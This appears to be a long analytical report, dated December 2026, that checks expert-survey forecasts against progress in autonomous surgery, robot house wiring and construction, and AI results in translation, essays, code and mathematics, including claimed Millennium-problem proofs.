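*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorted 49 robots into five levels of autonomy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared each robot, or a new version of it, between 2015 and 2023. None had reached the top two levels, which the table describes using terms from the review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*.

| Level | What the machine does | Cleared robots | Example |
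|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | Da Vinci |
| 2 | Carries out preset actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
| 3 | Draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4 | Plans, operates and adjusts the plan as needed while a surgeon oversees it | 0 | None |
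| 5 | Operates without human help | 0 | None |

Only Level 5 fits the survey's word "unaided", and even a Level 5 robot might do nothing outside the operating theatre.

Researchers sometimes disagree about a machine's level. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine removes the tissue while the clinician watches. Lee and colleagues put the same kind of bone-milling robot at Level 3. A claim that a robot has reached "Level 4" therefore means little unless it states which definition it uses.

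For years, hospitals have let machines cut patients by themselves in bone milling and laser eye surgery, but these operations are unusually predictable. Bone is rigid, so a scan taken beforehand still matches it during the operation, and the laser equipment holds the eye in place. Soft tissue changes shape whenever it is touched, bleeds, and moves with the patient's breathing. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* adds that different organs can look alike in texture and that the gut moves by itself. The article compares anatomy to the road in autonomous driving and predicts that it will delay fully autonomous surgery for a long time.

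### Sewing intestine in live pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the first well-known attempt to automate surgery on soft tissue. Its developers published an early version in May 2016, the month the survey opened, and in 2022 they reported a version that worked through keyhole incisions. The robot's task was to sew two ends of intestine together, which requires evenly spaced stitches because a gap can leak.

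STAR was built with conventional engineering. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a special camera tracked markers on the tissue in near-infrared light while software planned the stitches on a 3D model of the surface. The robot then followed a sequence of actions that its developers had written by hand. A person had to approve the plan before the robot started sewing.

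The 2022 version operated on four live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that its needle placement, stitch spacing and stitch depth were more consistent than those of expert surgeons. But *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that, in the live pigs, the robot placed only 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. That percentage fits a total of 86 stitches, about 21 per pig, with 57 placed correctly the first time. The robot needed roughly one extra attempt for every three stitches.

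These findings are compatible, because a robot that tries again until a stitch is right can still produce a very even row. STAR's reported advantage was consistency, not speed. It was also built around a single task, and automating another operation this way would have meant rewriting much of the software.

### How SRT-H turns words into movements

Axel Krieger, who had worked on STAR, next led a team at Johns Hopkins University that replaced the hand-written sequence with imitation learning. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting system, in which two neural networks control a da Vinci robot. The first network generates instructions in words, and the second turns them into movements.

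The system repeats this cycle every three seconds:

1. The first network receives the five latest images from the camera inside the body.
2. It produces an instruction for the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer, and a yes-or-no signal for whether the robot needs correcting.
3. If the signal is yes, the system passes on the correction. Otherwise it passes on the step.
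4. The second network combines that one instruction with images from the main camera and from cameras on the robot's wrists. It outputs about two seconds of movement for both arms, including how far to turn and open each gripper.

Because the instructions are in plain language, a surgeon can read what the robot is about to do and overrule it by speaking. With this arrangement, the robot can also use the same movement network for every step of the procedure.

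The researchers recorded people performing the procedure on gallbladders from 34 dead pigs. *ImitateCholec* presents the recordings as a public dataset with more than 18,000 demonstrations and about 20 hours of data. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as missing the target with a gripper, and then showed how to recover. Krieger told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that getting the right training data was the hardest part. The developers had to guess how the robot might fail and then act out those failures.

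### What SRT-H achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders, again from dead pigs, that were not in its training data. The procedure had 17 steps, in which the robot put three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cut the artery and the duct between the clips. It completed every step on all eight gallbladders.

The robot corrected its own mistakes six times per procedure on average, or about once every three steps, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show a few of these mistakes, including one where the clip applier was about to close on both tubes instead of one. Recovering from mistakes was the great weakness of the robots that build with LEGO, so the surgical robot's ability to correct itself is probably the most important result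 of the experiment.

The first network chose the right step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether the robot needed correcting 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction only 70% of the time. That 70% was evidently good enough, presumably because a slightly wrong correction did no harm and another instruction followed three seconds later, though a wrong cut would be much harder to recover from.

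SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than the expert surgeon it was compared with, although its movements were shorter and smoother. Krieger said the team had run the robot slowly on purpose, to leave time to intervene. For this test, the researchers altered the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same organs. A comparison with only one surgeon is weak evidence of how the robot's speed or skill compares with that of surgeons in general.

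ZME Science's headline overstates the result. The robot did only the second of the operation's three main parts, and did not free the gallbladder from the liver or remove it. People also loaded the clips and changed the tools while the robot paused.

Eight successes in a row are also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed in one operation out of four would have a 10% chance of such a run (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. A robot with the same injury rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 operations without this injury, so it would take about that many operations without one to show convincingly that a robot was safer than surgeons.

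A dead pig also cannot bleed or breathe. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the researchers tested the robot from different starting positions and with a dye that looked like blood, and that it still succeeded. But dye only changes how the tissue looks. In a living patient, blood from a torn artery can fill the camera's view within seconds, and the robot would have to stop the bleeding without seeing the artery. Krieger said in July 2025 that live pigs were the next step.

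### Live animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues in Seoul used a learned system to cut living tissue in 2026. They trained it to remove a rabbit's appendix with two general-purpose robot arms holding ordinary keyhole instruments. They believe this was the first time a learned policy had used an electric cutting tool in a live animal.

Researchers also found a new source of training data in operations done with hand-held instruments. Surgeons used these instruments for about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in a US sample of hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019. A da Vinci surgical robot can record the surgeon's movements, but operations with hand-held instruments leave only a video. Yee and colleagues attached small sensors to such instruments to measure their angle, their depth and how far the jaws were open. In tests on the team's own equipment, the sensors measured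 depth to within about 1.4 mm, while a method that used only video typically got the instrument's position wrong by 10.7 mm.

The robot learned from 849 recordings, totaling 135 minutes, of a surgeon working on four live rabbits. It then operated on four others and finished the procedure in three. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm as the surgeon handed over control, before the robot had moved on its own, and the surgeon completed the operation. The four rabbits it operated on all survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

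The robot did only a small part of each operation. The surgeon put the instruments in place and handed control to the policy. The robot then grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and cut, which took between 15 and 34 seconds. The surgeon also pressed a key to indicate which of the four phases the robot was in, because the phase-recognition software matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time.

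The robot got as far as closing its jaws on the right tissue in 81% of simulated attempts when it was given the correct phase, but in only 25% when it relied on phase-recognition software trained on surgical video. SRT-H's planner did the equivalent job very well on dead tissue, under conditions close to those of its training. The Seoul software failed with the camera used in the live operations, so choosing the next step may be harder to transfer to a new setting than carrying out the movements.

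The same experiment casts doubt on how much robots learn from dead tissue. Yee and colleagues trained some versions of the policy on dead rabbits before live ones, and others only on live ones. Training on dead rabbits first reduced errors when the policy had a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference when it had half or more. The two sets of recordings also differed in their sensors and cutting tools, so the state of the tissue may not fully explain the result.

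Other groups have automated tasks done by a surgeon's assistant. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) describes a robot that grasped and stretched the bowel during surgery on live pigs, while a person used the other instrument. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the camera throughout operations on live animals. It gave the surgeon a better view than a human assistant did, and surgeons reported a lower workload.

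| System | Tissue | Operations | The robot's part | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2022 | Live pigs | 4 | Sewing two ends of intestine together | About 66% of stitches right first time | Approved the plan |
| SRT-H, 2025 | Dead pigs | 8 | 17 clipping and cutting steps | 8 of 8 completed | Loaded clips, changed tools |
| Yee and colleagues, 2026 | Live rabbits | 4 | Grasping, lifting and cutting off the appendix | 3 of 4 completed | Placed instruments, chose each phase |
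| Humanoid, 2026 | Live pigs | 2 | None without a surgeon | 2 of 2 completed | Controlled every movement |

No learned system appears to have performed soft-tissue surgery on a human patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in people.

### What regulators have approved

The FDA treats surgical robots as moderate-risk devices. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 robots reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five had no such predecessor and went through a separate risk assessment. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their submissions, including all three Level 3 robots.

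This system suits machines that surgeons control, because the surgeon is responsible for the result and can make up for the machine's faults. It is much less suited to a robot that makes its own decisions. A series of small changes, each equivalent to the last, could produce a machine very different from the one that regulators first examined. Lee and colleagues note speculation that the FDA might class Level 4 and 5 robots as high-risk devices, which need its strictest approval. Such a robot might also count as practising medicine, which in the United States is more a matter for medical bodies than for the FDA.

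Regulators will also have to watch these robots operate, because tests on recorded surgery can mislead. As Yee and colleagues retrained more of their network's vision system, it predicted the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately. But in simulated operations, the share of attempts in which the robot strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

The FDA has cleared robots that mill bone or remove prostate tissue automatically, but in keyhole surgery it has approved autonomous functions only for supporting tasks. Krieger said in 2025 that the FDA had recently approved a camera that follows the surgery by itself, and expected automated suction and tissue holding to follow within a few years. As with trucks, a lack of approval would not by itself delay the milestone, but the machine must be better than a surgeon, and the trials that regulators ask for are the most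 practical way to test that.

### The rest of the job

Surgeons do much of their work outside the operating theatre, and some of their most important decisions are about whether to operate. Many people with gallstones never need an operation, and antibiotics alone can cure some cases of appendicitis. The surgeon has to weigh the scan, the patient's other illnesses and what the patient wants. None of the experiments tested any of this, because the researchers had chosen the operation before the robot started.

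During the operation, the surgeon's skill matters most when something is unusual. An inflamed gallbladder may stick to surrounding tissue, or an artery may take an unexpected course. The surgeon may have to stop, call for help or switch from keyhole to open surgery. Krieger's 34 pigs were healthy, and although their anatomy varied, so small a group could not include many rare arrangements. Chest surgery would be harder still, because the lungs move and the largest blood vessels are close by.

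After an operation, a surgeon has to notice that a fever on the third day may mean a leaking join, and decide whether to operate again. The surgeon is also responsible for the outcome. Legal responsibility affects whether machines are adopted rather than whether they can do the job, but a machine would still need the judgement that goes with it, such as recognising when a case is beyond its ability.

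Surgeons also perform many different procedures. Each learned system so far does part of one operation, after training on hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. To do the whole job, robots would need either recordings of almost everything surgeons do or a much better ability to apply what they learned in one operation to another. Collecting those recordings is less far-fetched than it was, now that many operations use da Vinci robots and there are new sensors for hand-held instruments.

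### Where AI is already strong

AI seems closest to a surgeon's level in interpreting images and planning. Software already turns a scan into a plan for milling a patient's bone. In an example from *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026), an AI system looked at a gallbladder operation and recommended clipping the duct and artery next, with suction as second choice and a little more dissection as third. It gave sensible reasons, but the duct and artery were in clear view, which is when the choice is easiest. The Seoul experiment also showed how badly such software can do with an unfamiliar camera.

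Machines also do well at precise, repetitive movements once the target is fixed, as in bone milling, and they can match experts' consistency even in soft tissue. They are weakest at handling unplanned events, which is the main reason to keep a surgeon in the room. Needing a surgeon there weakens the case that robots would lower costs. At SRT-H's speed, a surgeon watching one robot would spend about 41% longer on the clipping and cutting than a surgeon doing it personally. A surgeon watching two robots at once would spend about 30% less time per patient than one doing it personally (1.41 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.7), but could not rescue both patients at the same moment.

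Krieger says the aim is to help surgeons with a growing workload, "always" under their supervision, and not to replace them. Some of the human help SRT-H still needs is simple, such as loading its clips. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes plans for a humanoid assistant that could fetch tools and clean the theatre, and a similar robot might one day load the clips.

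The chance that surgery becomes fully automatable by 2035 is probably below 5%, since no robot has yet done a complete soft-tissue operation by itself, even in an animal. The forecast of 2053 is 18 years later and looks reasonable. In the ten years since the survey, robots have gone from sewing one kind of join with a hand-written program to learning several steps of an operation from recordings. If they can do whole operations on live animals and cope with serious bleeding by the early 2030s, the Asian respondents' date of 2047 will look more likely than the European respondents' 2062.

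## Wiring a new house and other building work

Wiring a new house has the latest 50% date of any physical task in the surveys, excluding whole occupations such as surgery, at about 2040. Only three of the 39 tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about in 2023 had later dates, all of them research in mathematics or machine learning.

By December 2026 nobody had shown a robot wiring a house. Robots had done separate pieces of the work, mostly in laboratories and commercial buildings.

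### What the robot has to do

The robot gets a one-sentence description and whatever information a person would get, such as plans of the house, and must do the whole job without further human input. The wording sets no limit on time, cost or hardware, so a slow and expensive machine built for the job would count. A new house is also much easier to wire than an old one, because electricians run most of the cable while the frame is still open.

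The task is hard because the robot has to do everything by itself. A LEGO booklet shows each step, but an electrical plan usually shows little more than where the sockets, switches and lights go. The electrician works out the cable routes and the order of work, and changes them if a plumber has already put a pipe in the way. The task's wording does not mention safety or building rules, but a fair reading requires wiring that works and would pass an inspection.

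### Plans and holes

Software can already do much of the planning. Augmenta's program routes conduit, the protective pipe for electric cables, through digital models of buildings. The company says the program cut modelling time from 320 hours to 96 for a two-storey data centre, and from 216 to 103 for a healthcare building. Both buildings are far more complex than a house.

Two commercial robots, Hilti's Jaibot and Fischer's BauBot, drill holes in ceilings for conduit and hangers. According to EC&M's *How Cobots Are Changing Electrical Job Sites* (2025), a planner using the Jaibot exports the position, depth and diameter of each hole from the building model, an operator logs in on site, and the robot drills the holes and reports where it made them. The robot therefore doesn't have to choose where to drill. In a wooden house, it would also have to drill sideways through dozens of studs, the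 upright timbers of the frame.

### Fixing a box to a stud

The closest experiment to house wiring took place at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, where a robot arm assembled a wall three feet square from studs, insulation, plywood and an electrical outlet (Muthumanickam, Boyd and Pless, 2024, *Robotics for Systems Integration in Buildings*). The arm placed an outlet box and its raceway, a metal channel for wires, on a stud lying flat, drove four screws to hold them, and then stood the stud upright in the wall.

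The arm followed a fixed program, so people had to put every part in an exact position. They also loaded the screws, changed the arm's tools and clamped the stud to stop it twisting. Even so, movements that had worked in simulation failed on the real wall. Studs jammed in their channels, and the weight of the outlet made its stud lean. The team added a wedge to keep it upright, but the wedge made the stud hang crooked in the gripper, so they bolted on a counterweight.

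Learned policies like those in the folding robots might handle such surprises better. But Muthumanickam and colleagues left the hardest material, the wires, for later work.

### Pulling and connecting cable

Cable changes shape as a robot handles it, much as cloth does. Jaya, Michalak and colleagues (2024) report in *Industrial Cabling in Constrained Environments* that people still do most of the pulling, clipping and plugging in, even in factories. Their robot picked up a cable, plugged in one end, clipped the cable in place and plugged in the other end. A simple guide turned the cable the right way round so that the robot could grip the plug again. A factory can keep such a guide in the same place for every product, but in a house each run of cable is different.

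A student team at UC Santa Barbara (2026) used a "vine robot" to carry two 100-foot data cables through 90 feet of conduit four inches wide. The robot is a vinyl tube that turns inside out at its tip, so it grows forward without dragging along the walls. The conduit guides the tube, but most American houses have none, and the cable has to pass through a small hole in one stud after another. A patent on USPTO.report describes, but does not demonstrate, a robot that would drive around a building site pulling wire between conduit openings.

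The World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 included a cable-connection contest to test vision, alignment and force control, according to AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026). Meta is testing robots on network connections in its data centres (TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*). Wiring a house takes more steps than pushing a network plug into a matching socket. The robot would have to strip the cable, fasten each bare copper wire and fold the stiff wires back into a shallow box.

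A robot would also have to do this hundreds of times. Suppose a house has 80 boxes with six connections each, 480 in all. If the robot made each connection correctly 99.9% of the time, it would wire the whole house without a mistake 62% of the time (0.999⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.62). At 99%, it would do so less than 1% of the time. A cheap tester finds swapped or missing wires, so the robot could fix them. A loose connection is more dangerous because it can pass the test and overheat months later.

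### Testing and the electrical code

Software can easily interpret a tester's readings, but the robot still has to reach every socket and switch. Much of the electrical code is also easy to turn into checks. For example, US rules generally require a cable support at least every four and a half feet and a socket within six feet of any point along a wall.

The work is also more awkward for a robot because it happens in two stages. An inspector normally looks at the cable before builders close the walls, and the electrician comes back afterwards to fit the sockets and switches. A robot would have to work both in an open timber frame and in finished rooms.

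| Step | Closest demonstration | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading plans | Augmenta's conduit routing in commercial buildings | Adapting the route to the house as built |
| Drilling | Jaibot and BauBot in ceilings | Choosing the holes, drilling through studs |
| Fixing boxes | One box on one stud (Muthumanickam and colleagues) | Working in a standing frame without help |
| Pulling cable | Two data cables through a pipe (UC Santa Barbara) | Threading cable through studs and securing it |
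| Connecting | Industrial plugs (Jaya and colleagues) | Stripping and joining bare wires |
| Testing and meeting the code | None in a whole house | Nearly all the physical work |

### Robots at work on building sites

Contractors use robots much more for measuring than for building. *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), by BuiltWorlds, a research firm that surveys contractors every year, found that 45% used robots for layout (marking where things should go) and 35% for scanning finished work. No other use exceeded 6%. One contractor told EC&M that marking a highway for joint-cutting used to take a surveyor and then a three-person crew with a tape measure, and now takes one surveyor and a layout robot.

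In the survey, 79% of contractors used robots to some degree in 2026, up from 29% a year earlier (BuiltWorlds (2026)). The rise was probably less steep than that, because when the 2025 results came out, Construction Dive (2025) reported that 46% of firms were actively using robots, down from 65% in 2024. The 79% also includes the 32% of respondents who had only piloted or trialled a robot. Another 19% used robots selectively, 16% used them regularly, and none called them a standard part of operations. These groups add up to 67%, so the 79% seems to include some even looser kind of use.

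Earth-moving has come closest to working without people. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics announced that its excavators were digging with no one in the cab on active American sites, after a year of supervised tests (Construction Dive). Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, names three projects in Texas and Nevada. The machines do rough work such as clearing earth and preparing for foundations. A site manager sets the plan, and an excavator that gets stuck sends a request for help. Bedrock advertises a kit that can be installed on existing excavators in a day, but so far it has deployed only new machines that it equipped and tested at its headquarters.

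Automating digging is more like automating driving than automating wiring, and several of Bedrock's founders came from Waymo. A bucket of earth can land a few inches off target without doing harm.

Drywall, or plasterboard, also suits robots because it is flat and stays still. Okibo's EG7+ sands, paints and finishes walls up to 24 feet high (BD+C, *Okibo launches EG7+, the autonomous painting robot*, 2025). The company claims it covers about 1,000 square feet an hour, and contractors have reported sanding up to five times faster than by hand (Construction Owners). Large contractors including Turner and Suffolk have increased their use of such tools, including Canvas, a competing drywall robot (BD+C, *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably*, 2025).

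The electrical contractor Rosendin has a robot for solar farms. The company says a two-person crew with the robot installs 350 to 400 panels in an eight-hour shift, three times as many as a crew of three or four working by hand. That would be roughly 4.5 to 6 times as many per worker. The robot lifts each panel into position, but people guide it into place, fasten it and make the electrical connections (The Robot Report).

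Bricklaying robots have been around for years, but in the BuiltWorlds survey they are among the uses at 6% or below. Some builders print or prefabricate walls instead. ABB supplied a robot arm that prints concrete walls on site for a Canadian housing project. In California, Cosmic uses robots to make wall, floor and roof panels, and people finish the houses (Metropolis).

The output figures in this table all come from the companies or their customers.

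| Work | Reported output | Where | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-moving (Bedrock) | 65,000 cubic yards on one project during supervised tests | Three named projects without operators in the cab | Set the plan, help machines that get stuck |
| Drywall finishing (Okibo) | About 1,000 square feet an hour | Sites including an entertainment venue in Pennsylvania | Other building work; Okibo calls the robot fully autonomous |
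| Solar panels (Rosendin) | 350 to 400 panels per shift | Solar farms | Guide, fasten and connect the panels |
| House panels (Cosmic) | Frame of a 2,000-square-foot house in as little as ten days | About 40 clients, most still at the design or permit stage | Finish the house |

ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* describes the supervised stage, when the excavators loaded trucks driven by people. One of Bedrock's current projects involves 1.2 million cubic yards, about 18 times as much.

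### Why building sites are difficult

A factory robot can repeat one movement for years, but a building site changes every day as walls go up and other trades leave materials on the floor. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* adds that people and machines constantly move around and network connections are often unreliable. A robot may also do well on one project and fail on the next. Brosque, who studies how people work with construction robots, told Sukel (2025) that the reasons range from cost to design.

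Getting the robot to the work is a separate problem. The arm in the wall experiment could reach four feet and lift about 11 pounds, so to wire a house it would need a base that could move, climb stairs and raise it to the ceiling. *Dual-Arm Construction Robot for Automatic Fixation of Structural Parts to Concrete Surfaces* (2024) notes that an earlier two-armed machine could get stuck in the corners of narrow corridors. The robot it describes comes apart so that workers can carry it in, but the force of drilling can more easily push a small, light robot off balance.

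The robot has to drill studs precisely. A common American stud is 3.5 inches deep, and the code requires at least 1.25 inches of wood on either side of a hole, or else a steel plate to protect the cable from nails and screws. Without a plate, the hole has to fit within the middle inch of the stud, so the centre of a three-quarter-inch hole can be at most an eighth of an inch, or about 3 mm, from the middle. If the robot stands on a floor that slopes by one degree, a drill one metre up will be about 17 mm out of place. The robot can use a camera near the drill to correct the error, but it has to measure again each time it moves.

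Prefabrication avoids many of these problems because a robot can work on the walls in a factory. The robot could install cable in each panel on a flat table, leaving only the joints between panels to be wired on site. But Muthumanickam and colleagues found that most prefabrication factories still made little use of robots.

### Forecasts for building work

ESPAI's only question about building work is about wiring a house, and its 50% date is 14 years away. The survey contains no forecast that construction workers would be automated by now, although people sometimes claim that AI experts predicted this and were wrong. Another survey may have asked about construction workers, but anyone making the claim would need to cite it.

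ESPAI's forecast for all occupations sets a lower limit on the chance of automating construction. Machines cannot automate every occupation without automating construction, so the chance for construction by any given year must be at least as high as the chance for all occupations. In 2023, the forecast for all occupations was 10% by 2037, so the chance for construction by then must be at least 10%. That limit is far too loose for the events of 2026 to contradict it. The ESPAI respondents did not predict that machines would replace construction workers by 2026, which would have been badly wrong.

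The wiring milestone had not been met by December 2026, but it is not overdue. A leading lab has perhaps a one in ten chance of being able to do the task by 2030, because robots would have to learn to thread and join cable and then do it reliably throughout a house. By 2040 the chance is probably better than even, because the task allows unlimited time and special hardware, and learned policies for home robots have already quickly become reliable at handling soft materials in unfamiliar rooms.

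## Language, mathematics and game tasks from the same surveys

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, 35 are not physical, and 29 of those were also in the 2016 survey. By December 2026, AI had completed 15 of the 35, including two in mathematics that respondents had expected to take until around 2050. AI has done much worse on the game tasks than people often suppose.

The 2016 dates below are again aggregate medians, counted from the end of May 2016. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the same tasks in 2023 against the median answers, which can lead to a different grade. The median answer for the school history essay was 2023, so Alexander found the forecast exactly right. The aggregate median was the start of 2026, which makes the forecast about three years too late.

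### Translation, essays, code and fiction

| Task | 2016 forecast | 50% date | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur-level translation | 8 years | Mid-2024 | Met, about 2024 | Human ratings in a translation contest |
| School history essay | 9.6 years | Start of 2026 | Met, 2023 | GPT-4's mark in a US history exam |
| Simple Python code | 8.2 years | Summer 2024 | Met, 2021 | OpenAI's Codex |
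| Putnam competition | 33.8 years | Early 2050 | Met, late 2025 | Scores above the best students' |
| Publishable mathematics | 43.4 years | Late 2059 | Disputed | Hundreds of new results in October 2026 |
| Best-selling fiction | 33 years | Mid-2049 | Not met | No acknowledged AI book known to have reached the list |

The translation task only requires AI to match a fluent speaker with no skill as a translator. In 2023 Alexander still marked it as unmet. A year later, human raters at WMT, an annual translation contest, put the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. Such a system very probably translates better than an untrained bilingual person, so AI seems to have reached the standard roughly when forecast. The exact year is uncertain because nobody ran the comparison that the survey described.

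The essay had to earn high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, got the highest possible mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes long written answers. It did badly on the two English exams, but the survey task was a history essay. Plagiarism detectors look for copied text, and a language model mostly writes new sentences. Detectors of AI writing are a different tool and were not part of the question.

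For the Python task, the system had to write readable code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. Codex could do this in 2021. The question gives the system "only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples. That limit most naturally applies to what the system receives with the request, not to what it learned beforehand, so Codex probably isn't disqualified by having seen many quicksort programs in training.

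Writing best-selling fiction is the only one of these six tasks that AI has clearly not done. In a 2025 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, trained writers compared short passages in the style of well-known authors and preferred those by AI models fine-tuned on the author's books to those by expert human writers. Holding a reader's interest for the hundreds of pages of a novel is harder. The forecast date is still more than 22 years away.

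### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is a yearly mathematics contest for university students in North America. It has 12 problems worth ten points each, and many entrants score only a few points. In 2016, the median survey respondent expected AI to match the best entrants in 2051. By 2022, the median answer had moved to 2027.

AI met the milestone in late 2025, about 24 years before the predicted date. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions in training. This was not a concern with the next contest, in December, because its 12 problems were new. AxiomProver, a system from the Californian start-up Axiom, solved all of them with computer-checked proofs, though some took it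 longer than the six hours students were given.

### From contest problems to new theorems

A contest problem has a known solution that a good student can find in an hour or so, but a research problem may have no solution, and nobody knows which methods will help. Respondents in 2016 accordingly expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants almost ten years before it produced publishable mathematics.

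The actual gap was probably under a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop".

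Under the survey's wording, the AI must come up with theorems good enough for a top journal and prove them "routinely and autonomously". Several hundred results in one release are enough for "routinely", and some of the year's results would clearly interest the best journals. But it is doubtful that the AI came up with the theorems, because the famous results answered questions that people had already asked.

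Whether the milestone has been met is therefore disputed, but the forecast was almost certainly decades too late. A lab that can produce hundreds of proofs could probably also get its system to propose good theorems within a year. If the October results count, they came 33 years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey and 19 years before the date in the 2023 survey, whose respondents expected the milestone to take another 22 years.

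### One Millennium problem from a list

In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a question that seemed even harder. The AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans". The combined forecast was 27 years, or late 2050, which was the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems, only one of which mathematicians had solved before 2026. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. This question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

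On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and decided to try an unreleased model on all the open ones and a few other problems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the Navier–Stokes solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. These agents were copies of the model that worked on their own and exchanged messages with each other. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 and cost millions of dollars in computing, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

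The agents found that a smooth force can drive a fluid that starts at rest into a singularity while its energy stays finite. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

This is very close to what the survey described, since OpenAI gave its system a list of problems and the system solved one. However, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts.

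OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. That possibility affects who deserves credit more than whether the milestone was met, because "without more input from humans" restricts help after the AI receives the task, and every language model learns from human mathematics beforehand. The condition would fail if a researcher had suggested the method to the agents during the run, which OpenAI's statement makes unlikely.

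The milestone was met in September 2026, 24 years before the predicted date and less than three years after the survey. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the team had not expected the model to solve any of the problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The result of November 2026 is more famous but fits the survey's question less well. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number *s* with real part above 1 is

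*ζ(s)* = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part exactly ½. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If *π(x)* is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is a standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies, for *x* of at least 2,657,

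|*π(x)* − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / 8*π*

where the *π* on the right is the usual 3.14. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. He put its length at more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports. Nobody could check that by reading it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers established within a day that the proof was correct:

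1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file of raw proof steps.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted every step. Two of these come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false argument.

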